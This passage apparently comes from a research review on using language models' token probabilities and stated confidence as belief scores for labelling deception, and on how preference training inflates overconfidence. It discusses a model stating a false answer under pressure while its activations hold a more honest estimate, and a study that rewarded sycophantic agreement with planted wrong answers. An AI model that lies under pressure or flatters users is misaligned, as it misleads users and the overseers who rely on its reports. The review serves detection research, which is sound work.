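| Add or subtract the average difference between high-confidence and low-confidence cases | Confidence rose or fell when they did this at the newline, most strongly in layers 21–25, or at the colon in layers 30–35. The control token had no effect. |
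| Replace the answer with uninformative averages, then restore the original activations of one token | Without the answer, confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring the newline at layer 25 recovered 24% of the loss, and restoring the control recovered none. |
| Replace one token's activations with an average | Ratings became less stable when the token was the newline or the colon, but not when it was the control. |
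| Insert the newline's activations from another question | Confidence moved towards the rating of the other question. |
| Stop the colon from drawing on particular earlier tokens | Blocking the newline changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking the control. |

The swap is the most informative of these because the rating moved in the direction of the inserted activations even though the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two cases with similar confidence had no comparable effect, so the change was not just a result of disturbing the model. The blocking experiment suggests that information about confidence moves from the answer to the newline, and later from the newline to the colon. This was in a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. In the longer prompt with ten phrases, blocking the direct link from newline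 to colon had no effect, probably because the information could also pass through the many tokens in between.

The evidence that the model makes an assessment at the newline is strong, because several interventions agree and intervening on the neighbouring token has no effect. However, restoring the newline recovered only a quarter of the lost confidence, so it is not the only source. Kumaran and colleagues found a similar pattern with other questions and with the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. In the reasoning model Magistral Small, replacing the newline's activations with an average made no difference, apparently because information about confidence was spread across the preceding reasoning.

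They also tested whether the rating only reflects the token probabilities. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens explained 4.9% of the variance in the ratings when Gemma gave the answer and the rating in the same run, and 8.4% when it rated the answer in a separate run. Combining six summaries of the token probabilities, including the lowest and the first, raised this only to 10.0%. The activations at the newline explained another 38%.

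Stated confidence therefore contains information that these summaries lack. But the ratings were worse at identifying correct answers than the average log-probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.75. The ratings also varied between the two runs, which presented the instructions in different orders, and one set explained only 40% of the variance in the other. An analyst with access to both signals has reason to collect both.

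The two-stage process leaves open how pressure to deceive would affect the model's stated confidence. It could change the assessment at the newline, or only the rating that the model writes. In the second case, the stated number would be false, but the activations would still contain a more honest estimate. Kumaran and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest a related experiment for future work, in which the model is instructed to respond "confidently" or "uncertainly" to find out which stage changes.

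### Whether models act on their confidence

A model could contain an assessment of its answers that doesn't affect what it does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested for an effect by letting models decline to answer. They wrote four answer options for each of 1,000 hard factual questions. Each model answered the questions once, then again with a fifth option to abstain.

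When GPT-4o had to answer every question, its accuracy was 63.7%. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%. The researchers calculated its confidence from token probabilities in the first round and rescaled it to match accuracy. This confidence predicted abstention much better than question difficulty did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

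To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues manipulated confidence inside Gemma 3 27B:

1. They selected questions that the model had answered correctly with the option to abstain present.
2. For each question, they calculated the margin between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining.
3. They averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt for 25 questions with a large margin and 25 with a small one, and took the difference.
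4. They added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 500 other questions.

Without any intervention, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. Abstention rose to 66.5% under the strongest intervention towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% under the strongest towards high confidence. Between these two extremes, the share of questions Gemma answered rose from about a third to nearly all, while its accuracy on those it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

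The experiment shows that the model's activations contain a direction that controls abstention. It is less certain that this direction represents confidence, because the margin used to find it includes the probability of abstaining. Adding the difference might partly change the model's chance of picking the fifth option, abstaining, regardless of its confidence in the other four. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to the real answers. But Gemma always gave its most probable option, so a large enough shift would necessarily reduce abstention.

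The manipulation also used token probabilities, not stated confidence. The evidence about stated confidence is correlational, but it covers four models: GPT-4o, Gemma, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. After the first round, each model rated its confidence in its answers using ten phrases. These ratings predicted which questions it would later decline, even after controlling for token-based confidence and question difficulty. Stated and token-based confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4.

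Stated confidence was worse than token-based confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it still improved predictions of what the models did. This counts in favour of using it as a belief score, because a deception label needs to reflect what a model treats as true, and willingness to act on an answer is evidence of that even when the answer is wrong.

However, models do not necessarily use confidence the way a prompt tells them to. Kumaran and colleagues also told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a given threshold. When its token-based confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but according to their fitted model, it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. A percentage in an instruction can evidently mean something different from the same percentage calculated from token probabilities.

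### A few favourite numbers

Models use only a small part of the scale when they state their confidence. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to classify film reviews as positive or negative and to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. It used only eight values across the whole dataset, the lowest being 60, and more than half its ratings were 95. Across four classification tasks, the five most common values made up 92% of its ratings on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings also clustered on a few values.

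The absence of values below 50 is reasonable when there are two labels, since a model that gave its choice less than 50% should have chosen the other one. The coarse steps are a problem in any task. Suppose a user wants at least 98% accuracy on the film reviews. Discarding the 23.6% of answers with the lowest confidence leaves an accuracy of 97.9%, but the next available threshold discards 39.7%, because many answers have the same stated confidence. A deception label has the same problem, since a small change in the cut-off for disbelief could reclassify hundreds of claims at once.

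The remedy that Merdjanovska and colleagues propose is to use the probabilities of the digits. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits in each position. The improved estimate is the average over all of them:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

Both sums run over the digits *d* from 0 to 9. Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.7, 8 with 0.2 and 6 with 0.1, and the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with 0.2. The first sum is 63 + 16 + 6 = 85 and the second is 4, so the estimate is 89 instead of 95.

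The calculation is approximate because it treats the two digits as independent, although the model's probabilities for the second digit depend on the first. The error is usually small because the tens digit affects the total far more than the units digit. The method also requires each digit to be a separate token.

| Qwen3-32B, average of four tasks | Stated number | Average over digits |
|---|---|---|
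| Share of replies with the five most common values | 92% | 1% |
| AUROC | 0.661 | 0.670 |
| ECE | 0.235 | 0.234 |

Each task now had at least 630 distinct values, compared with 12 or fewer before. On the film reviews, a user could reach 98% accuracy by discarding 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. But ECE was practically unchanged and AUROC rose only slightly, so averaging over digits gives a finer scale but does little to reduce overconfidence or separate right answers from wrong ones. It also requires token probabilities, which are unavailable for many of the models that make stated confidence attractive. For those models, a researcher can average the stated numbers from several samples. With four samples, this worked about as well for discarding doubtful answers but took roughly four times as much computation.

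Stated confidence also clusters at high values in models that reason before answering. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, collected ten responses to each of a large set of mathematics problems from three small open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and the confidence stated for wrong answers also clustered at high values. These problems have many possible answers, so the two-label explanation doesn't apply. Reward models that score confident answers higher may contribute to the clustering.

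Rewarding a model for accurate confidence does not necessarily break the habit. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that combines correctness and the Brier score:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not improve. The model mainly moved between a few high confidence values until their average was closer to its accuracy. When Wang and colleagues compared an easier mathematics test with a harder one, the trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder test, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

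Their explanation is that a model learns about a confidence value only when it happens to state it. If it states value *i* with probability πᵢ, the push towards that value in training is

πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

where uᵢ is the expected reward for stating the value and J is the average reward over all values. Suppose that a model has a 60% chance of being right and states 0.95 in 99% of its attempts and 0.60 in the other 1%. Stating 0.60 would earn a better reward, but the push towards it is only 0.001. If the model used both values equally often, the push would be 0.031, about 25 times stronger. A model that starts with almost no low values is therefore slow to learn when to use them.

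### Two scores for the same answer

Researchers often compare stated confidence with token probabilities to decide which is more reliable. Kim and Kang also tested how the result changes with the prompt used to get the token score. Each model gave its answer and stated confidence in one reply, and they kept both fixed while varying that prompt. The table gives averages over their 20 combinations of model and dataset.

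| Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token score after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token score after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Stated confidence ranks answers better than the first of the two token scores but worse than the second. A study could therefore favour either signal, even with the same model, answers and stated confidence. The token score's average expected calibration error (ECE) barely changed, but only because underconfidence was replaced by overconfidence. In 8 of the 20 combinations, changing the prompt changed which signal had the lower ECE, by a margin too large to put down to chance.

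The instruction to give a short guess matters more than the request for a probability, so even two prompts that don't mention confidence can lead to different conclusions. Kim and Kang recommend that researchers publish the full prompt they used to get the token score and the rule for marking answers as correct, and that they report AUROC alongside ECE.

A fair comparison must also follow what Kim and Kang call the alignment rule, which requires the stated confidence, the token score and the verdict on correctness to refer to the same answer. A study breaks the rule if it compares the model's stated confidence in its own answer with the token score of the reference answer. When Kim and Kang deliberately scored the reference answers instead, using the prompt that had produced the model's answers, the average token score fell by 0.458. A reader could easily mistake such a drop for a disagreement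 between the model's stated confidence and its token probabilities.

The same rule applies to deception labels. Suppose a model says "Sydney" under pressure but replies "Canberra, 90%" when asked neutrally. The 0.90 is its confidence in Canberra. An analyst who used it as the belief score for Sydney would calculate a disbelief of 0.10 and classify a probable lie as sincere. The analyst has to ask how likely "Sydney" is to be correct. Likewise, the gap Γ is meaningful only if commitment and belief refer to the same claim.

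Kim and Kang tested how well models rate answers that someone else supplies, which is close to what this step requires. They filled in the model's guess themselves and had the model write only the probability. When the answer belonged to a different question, the average confidence was 0.183, so the models could reject obviously unsuitable answers. They had far more trouble with plausible ones. The correct answer received only 0.056 more than a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. In 46% of these pairs, both answers got the same number, and in 22% the wrong answer got a higher one.

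The wording of a correct answer had a larger effect than this. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, confidence was 0.114 higher for the standard form than for the first alternative listed. A label could therefore change more with the phrasing of a claim than with its truth. As with token scores, it helps to put the asserted claim and its rivals in the same form before comparing them.

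When a model answered a question wrong, it rated its own wrong answer 0.044 higher than another model's wrong answer, and about as high as the correct one. Kim and Kang suggest that the higher rating may reflect agreement with the model's own belief, since the prompt did not say who had written the answer. If so, stated confidence gives some evidence that a model believes its wrong answer, but a difference of 0.044 is too small to show this for a single question.

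## What preference training does to the signals

Base models' token probabilities are fairly well calibrated on factual questions. But an analyst who suspects deception is usually dealing with an assistant, and most assistants have had preference training. This training changes the probability of each answer for reasons that may be unrelated to its truth. The change can affect all three signals, because P(True) is itself a token probability and a model also generates its stated confidence from token probabilities.

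### How a reward changes a probability

RLHF rewards a model for high-scoring answers and penalises it for moving away from the reference model. For a prompt *x*, the training algorithm looks for the probabilities π(y | x) that maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) × r(x, y) − β × Σ π(y | x) × ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Both sums run over all possible answers *y*. The first is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the reference model's, and β sets how much this distance costs. The solution takes three steps:

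1. Since r equals β × ln e^(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm. This gives J(π) = −β × Σ π × ln [π / (π_ref × e^(r/β))].
2. The products π_ref × e^(r/β) do not add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into probabilities, called π*.
3. J(π) then equals β × ln Z − β × Σ π × ln (π / π*). Z does not depend on π, and the remaining sum is a KL divergence, which is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise. J is therefore highest at π*.

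The ideal end point of training is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

DPO aims at the same end point but uses the formula in reverse, to get the reward from the model's probabilities. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives this implied reward as β × ln (π / π_ref).

Z cancels out when comparing two answers:

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

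Suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, and the reward for A is higher by 2β. Preference training multiplies the odds of A by e² ≈ 7.39, from 1.5 to 11.1, which raises its probability to 0.92. If the reward for A was higher because of a tidier layout or a more assured tone, the model looks almost certain even though it has learned nothing about the question. If the reward for B had been higher by 2β instead, B's probability would have risen from 0.4 to 0.83, making it the more probable answer.

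A reward can also carry information about which answer is true. If the people who compare answers know the subject, moving towards their choice is partly justified, but the size of the move depends on β as well as on how reliable they are. With β = 1, a reward difference of 2 multiplies the odds in favour of A by 7.4. People would prefer A about 88% of the time at that difference, so the change is about right if they pick the true answer that often and do so independently of the model. With β = 0.1, a reward difference of only 0.2 has the same effect, although people would prefer A just 55% of the time. Ten independent judgements of that reliability would be needed to justify a change that large.

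The effect on calibration depends on which answers training rewards. Suppose a calibrated model answers many two-answer questions like this one, and its preferred answer is right 60% of the time. If training always rewards the answer the model already preferred, accuracy stays at 60% while confidence rises to 0.92. If training rewards an answer chosen at random, accuracy falls to 50% while average confidence rises to 0.87. The model becomes overconfident in both cases, but an accuracy test would not detect the change in the first case.

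Real training does not reach this ideal end point exactly. It stops after a limited number of steps, and the reward applies to whole responses, in which the factual answer may be only a few words.

### Preference collapse

Researchers call it preference collapse when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, leaving little for alternatives that many people would have preferred. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes the simplest case, in which training has no penalty for diverging from the reference model. All the probability then goes to the answer with the highest reward, even if the next-highest reward is only slightly lower.

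A penalty does not always prevent collapse. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives this formula for two answers, which matches the general solution with β = 1:

p(A) = p_ref(A) × p_reward(A) / [p_ref(A) × p_reward(A) + p_ref(B) × p_reward(B)]

Here p_reward is the share of people who, according to the reward model, would prefer each answer. If the reference model gives A a probability of 0.99 and 60% of people prefer B, the trained model still gives A a probability of 0.985. The KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference that was already one-sided, and replacing KL divergence with a related measure of distance does not solve the problem.

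Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that preference collapse explains why preference-trained models are overconfident on exams. They describe a model as collapsing when its relative probability for the preferred answer exceeds the share of people who prefer it:

π(preferred) / [π(preferred) + π(rejected)] > P(people prefer it)

The example with β = 0.1 fits this description, since a model that started with an even split would give a probability of 0.88 to an answer that 55% of people prefer. Xiao, Hou and colleagues say the tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. The preference-trained models they studied had ECEs between 14% and 20%.

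This last step is the weakest part of the explanation. The formulas apply to responses that the reward model scores, which are mostly longer texts, not single exam letters. We would expect overconfidence on letters if the tendency carried over, but the overconfidence could also have other causes, including the instruction tuning that comes before preference training.

### Calibration before and after

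OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known before-and-after comparison. OpenAI took a subset of MMLU questions, grouped the options by the probability that GPT-4 gave them, and plotted how often the options in each group were correct. The base model was "highly calibrated", but the finished model was significantly less so.

GPT-4's knowledge hardly changed between the base model and the RLHF model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives their average scores on the multiple-choice parts of various exams as 73.7% and 74.0%, though scores on individual exams rose or fell by several points. Stable accuracy with worse calibration resembles the case where the reward favours answers that the model already preferred. However, the training also made the model's answers more truthful, as GPT-4 improved greatly on TruthfulQA after RLHF. OpenAI published no details of the training method,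 so nobody outside the company can tell which stage harmed calibration.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) repeated the comparison on six open models and also separated the effect of training from that of the chat format. It tested each base model with a plain prompt, then the finished model with the same plain prompt, and then the finished model with the chat template that an assistant normally receives, which marks the user's and assistant's turns. It measured confidence on MMLU by the probabilities of the four option letters. The table gives the ECE.

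| Model | Base | Finished model, plain prompt | Finished model, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| **Average** | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

ECE rose by an average of 15.8 percentage points from base model to chat use, with 13.1 points due to training and 2.7 to the chat template. Accuracy also rose, from 68.1% to 72.9%. Calibration got worse in all six models, though without Gemma 3 4B the average rise in ECE would be about 12 points.

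The paper describes these figures as covering all four options of each question, but they fit better if they cover only the chosen answer. Gemma 3 4B's ECE of 0.421 in chat use is almost equal to its error rate of 0.419, as it would be if the model were nearly certain of every answer it chose. Its Brier score of 0.416 is higher than is possible at that accuracy with four probabilities that sum to at most 1. This discrepancy does not affect the direction of the result, but it matters when comparing the values with those of another study.

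Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the main cause "instruction tuning", their term for all the training between the base model and the finished one. Their comparison cannot separate the effects of learning from examples and learning from preferences.

### Asking the same models for their confidence

The team also asked the models directly how confident they were. They presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and collected three scores for it: P(True), a percentage, and a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". The table shows the average ECE over the six models.

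| Setting | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Finished model, plain prompt | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Finished model, chat template | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |

All three scores were worse in the finished models, and P(True) had the lowest error in every setting. Tian and colleagues' 2023 results favoured stated confidence, but their main comparison was with the frequency of sampled answers. Stated confidence could do better than sampling and still do worse than P(True), so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

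The two teams also scored different answers. Tian and colleagues scored only the model's best guess, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored every option, so three-quarters of the answers they rated were wrong. Scoring every option greatly raises the ECE of a model that rates every answer highly. Suppose a model gives 85% to every answer, and its own choices are right 73% of the time. Its ECE is 0.12 on its own choices and 0.60 on all four options, a quarter of which are right. The second figure is close to the 0.608 in the table.

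The prompts differed as well. In the chat setting, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about one option at a time, in a second turn. Both choices had also made calibration worse in the 2023 study. They converted "very high" to 1.0, so a model that used this phrase for a wrong option received the largest possible error. The 2023 study used mostly commercial assistants, while the newer one used open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Size alone probably does not explain the gap, because even Llama 3.1 70B had an ECE of 0.414 for percentages and 0.113 for P(True).

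The two results are therefore compatible, but the newer one is more relevant to deception labels because it includes ratings for claims that the model would not have chosen itself. The percentages in the newer study were too high, and they also seem to have failed to separate right options from wrong ones. The ECEs do not show this second problem, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues generally saw no clear difference between confidence in correct options and in incorrect ones.

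### Answers presented as the model's own

A model's confidence in an answer also depended on who appeared to have given it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message. The table shows the increase in average confidence, in percentage points, when the answer was in the assistant's turn.

| Test | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
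|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, six open models | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU without listed options, six open models | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), six open models | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA, six open models | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| MMLU, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

On MMLU, every open model was significantly more confident in answers presented as its own, in the assistant's turn, than in answers in the user's message, by all three methods. The difference in percentage ratings was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B but 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B. The ratings of a question's four options should add up to 100%, but the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, for answers in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's message.

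Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. They suggest that the model treats any answer it gave as one it must have been confident in. That assumption would be reasonable in an ordinary conversation, because a model is more likely to write answers that it rates as probable. It was false in the experiment, because the researchers had presented each of the four options as the model's own answer. It may also be false for a claim that a model made under pressure from a prompt. If an analyst then asks for P(True) in the same conversation, the score could be too high and make the claim look more sincere than it was.

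Part of the difference may come from the prompts. For percentages and phrases, one version asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", and the first version also used more turns. The study also does not show that preference training causes the bias, because it ran base models without chat turns and so had no comparable test for them.

The result is not evidence against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point out that a sycophantic model should have been more confident in the user's answers. But the user in their prompts supplied an answer with the question without claiming to believe it, so the model had little to agree with.

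### Rewards for sounding confident

The reward model may directly reward high stated confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with RewardBench, a dataset that pairs a better response to each prompt with a worse one. The researchers added a line to the responses giving a confidence score on a scale of 0 to 10, drawn at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence.

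In the most direct test, reward models compared two copies of the same response that differed only in their stated confidence score. They consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether the response was the better or worse one in its original preference pair. When Leng and colleagues gave the better response a low score and the worse response a high one, the reward models chose the worse response much more often than they had without the scores. The same bias appeared in a reward model made for RLHF and in a DPO-trained model whose probabilities served as an implicit reward.

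Suppose a model states high confidence for 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and low confidence for the rest. If such a bias adds 2β to the reward for every high-confidence answer, the formula for the end point of training gives new shares of 95% and 83%. The model is then more confident on average, but its ratings are less informative. Their AUROC falls from 0.65 to 0.56 because nearly every answer now gets the same rating.

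Leng and colleagues found higher stated confidence after preference training. They compared two pairs of models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Each pair consisted of a model before and after preference training, which used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF, in one pair and DPO in the other. The confidence scores were spread widely over the scale before the training and clustered near the top afterwards.

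They then trained their own models and tested them on six datasets. According to their summary, ordinary PPO generally raised accuracy but raised ECE and lowered AUROC. However, ECE fell for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA and SciQ.

The causal explanation is incomplete because the prompts for ordinary PPO never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model had little opportunity to favour high scores during training. For the explanation to hold, the language model would have to learn a more general habit, such as an assured tone, and carry it over to numerical scores when asked for them. This is plausible, but the test with identical responses does not show that it happened.

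Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded overconfidence much more explicitly. Sahoo used an algorithm called GRPO to train Qwen3-8B with a reward of one point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, a penalty of one point for contradicting it, and a bonus of up to half a point for language that expressed certainty. A control version learned correct trivia answers by imitation. Sahoo then tested all three versions on 1,000 MMLU questions, using the probabilities of the option letters.

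| Version | ECE | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either training | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 | 55.6% |
| Trained on correct trivia answers | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 | 53.9% |
| Rewarded for sycophancy | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 | 54.9% |

The rise of 0.006 over the starting model is far from statistically significant (p = 0.38), as is the difference from the control (p = 0.41). Sahoo acknowledges this and calls the effect "directional". A change this small is not the collapse described in the paper's title, but the experiment used one model and 750 training steps, so it does not rule out a larger effect from stronger training.

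Sahoo's experiment also did not measure stated confidence, although the reward favoured confident language. A model could learn to sound certain and agree with false suggestions while its letter probabilities on neutral questions stayed the same, which would support using those probabilities as belief scores. But showing this would require knowing how sycophantic the model had become, and Sahoo's main evidence that its behaviour changed is a rise in the training loss. It is also unclear what kind of model the experiment started with. Sahoo describes it as raw pretrained weights but attributes the small effect partly to the model's "instruction-tuned resistance". If the model had already been trained as an assistant, it may have lost some calibration before the experiment.

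### Which stage of training harms calibration

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, concluded that instruction tuning harmed calibration and that RLHF did little further harm. They trained LLaMA-7B to imitate answers from either Alpaca, which a GPT model had generated, or OpenAssistant, which human volunteers had written. They then applied RLHF to a version trained on Alpaca. At each stage, they measured calibration on predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of names in Wikipedia passages, and answering MMLU questions.

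Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse. Training on Alpaca worsened it more than training on OpenAssistant, and calibration usually declined further with each of the three passes through the data. RLHF caused no significant further change, even after three passes.

This does not show that RLHF is harmless to a well-calibrated model. Zhu and colleagues compared the RLHF model with the Alpaca version, which was already miscalibrated, and concluded only that RLHF might do no further harm. They also used LoRA for the RLHF stage, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In their instruction-tuning experiments, LoRA greatly reduced the damage to calibration, so it could have limited the damage during RLHF as well.

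Later studies differ on how much of the miscalibration comes from instruction tuning. Nakkiran and colleagues found clear miscalibration in the DPO version of Mistral-7B but not in the instruction-tuned one. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed Llama 3.1 8B through the stages of Tülu 3, a training recipe whose data and intermediate models are public. The model's overconfidence in wrong answers first appeared with instruction tuning, then increased with DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning.

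*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares three versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on the same data from seven tasks, one by imitation, one by reinforcement learning and one by DPO. The imitation version had an ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879. The reinforcement-learning version had an AUROC of 0.809, and the DPO version's was similar. The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so imitation seems to have repaired its calibration.

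| Source | Model | After imitation | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | Worse calibration | No significant further change |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Fairly good calibration | Clear miscalibration |
| *The Alignment Paradox* | Llama 3.1 8B | Inflated confidence | Further inflation |
| *Know When You're Wrong* | Qwen3-4B | Good calibration | Worse ranking of answers |

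The results conflict less when we consider the text the models learned to imitate. The loss in imitation training favours calibrated probabilities, but only on the kind of text in the training data. In *Know When You're Wrong*, that data came from the same tasks as the test and included examples of judging answers. Zhu and colleagues trained for several passes on a small set of general instructions, which can make a model too sure of the patterns in that set without improving its probabilities on exam questions. Instruction tuning can therefore help or harm calibration, depending on the data and the number of passes.

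Preference training can be expected to harm calibration more consistently, because its reward includes no incentive for accurate probabilities. But all these comparisons used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and most covered a single model. The evidence that finished assistants are less well calibrated than their base models is much stronger than the evidence about how much each training stage contributes.

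### Rewards for correct answers

Token probabilities can also become overconfident when the reward depends on truth instead of human approval. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answer, for instance against the known solution to a mathematics problem. The reward does not depend on whether the model's probabilities are accurate. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has 40%. A model that samples them in those proportions will be right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If it always gives the first answer, it will be right 60% of the time, so training pushes that answer's probability towards 1.

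Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, observed such a change when they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. Its average confidence on AIME24, a set of competition problems, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured with a version of ECE that includes only the groups in which confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was already very overconfident before the training and became somewhat more so.

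If several responses are correct, a model trained without a term to encourage variety can divide its probability among them in any way and earn the same reward. Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that any optimal model trained this way puts all its probability on a single correct response, but that conclusion is too strong. The reward still discourages leaving probability on wrong answers, which is enough to explain the overconfidence.

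Reinforcement learning can make a reasoning model's confidence less trustworthy before it starts to reason and still leave a useful signal after it finishes. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a model trained this way was poorly calibrated before reasoning, but its confidence afterward was better at picking out reliable attempts than that of models trained by other methods.

### Missing figures for current models

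Developers rarely publish the calibration results needed to check any of this on a current model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed reports and system cards for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no such results. They describe the review, which dates from around May 2026, as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. They name OpenAI's GPT-4 report as a notable exception that later releases did not follow.

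Outside researchers can measure a commercial assistant's calibration, but they cannot repeat OpenAI's before-and-after comparison unless the developer gives them access to the base model.

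## Correcting the signals, and what their errors do to a deception label

Preference training can distort a model's probabilities differently from one answer to the next. A single adjustment, which could reverse a uniform distortion, may then bring average confidence into line with accuracy but still leave the wrong belief score for a particular claim.

### One temperature for every answer

Temperature scaling is the simplest correction. The analyst applies the sampling-temperature formula, with its power of 1/*T*, to the model's answer probabilities. A *T* above 1 makes an overconfident model less certain. To find *T*, the analyst tries different values on questions with known answers and keeps the one that gives the best calibration. With two possible answers, the method divides the log-odds by *T*:

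ln [p_new / (1 − p_new)] = ln [p / (1 − p)] / T

Kadavath and colleagues tried this on assistants that Anthropic had trained with RLHF. The assistants looked very poorly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. When there are two possible answers, that temperature lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.86. Kadavath and colleagues call the test a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways no temperature can correct.

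The formula for the end point of preference training shows when the method should work. If an answer's reward rises in proportion to its log-probability under the reference model, training raises every probability to the same power, and a single temperature restores them all. A reward for layout or tone instead adds a fixed amount to an answer's log-odds. The table shows the effect of adding 2.

| Probability before training | After training | Temperature that restores it | Result with a temperature of 3 |
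|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.917 | 5.9 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.985 | 1.9 | 0.80 |

No single temperature restores both probabilities. A temperature of 3 leaves the model too confident on one kind of question and not confident enough on the other. If both kinds are equally common and the original probabilities were calibrated, average confidence after this correction is 0.75, the same as accuracy, so comparing only the averages would not reveal either error.

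Temperature scaling also keeps the answers in the same order. If a reward has made a model favour the less probable of two answers, no temperature can reverse that. A very high temperature only brings both answers' probabilities close to 0.5.

### Further training on known answers

Xiao, Hou and colleagues change the model itself, using a method they call calibration-aware fine-tuning. They train a finished assistant to give the right letter on multiple-choice questions, using the same kind of loss that base models are trained with. They trained on 3,000 questions from a medical exam set, a science set and MMLU, and tested on 2,000 other questions from these sources and 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, a separate science test. The table gives the ECE for four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

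| Model | Same sources: before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning | ARC: before | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

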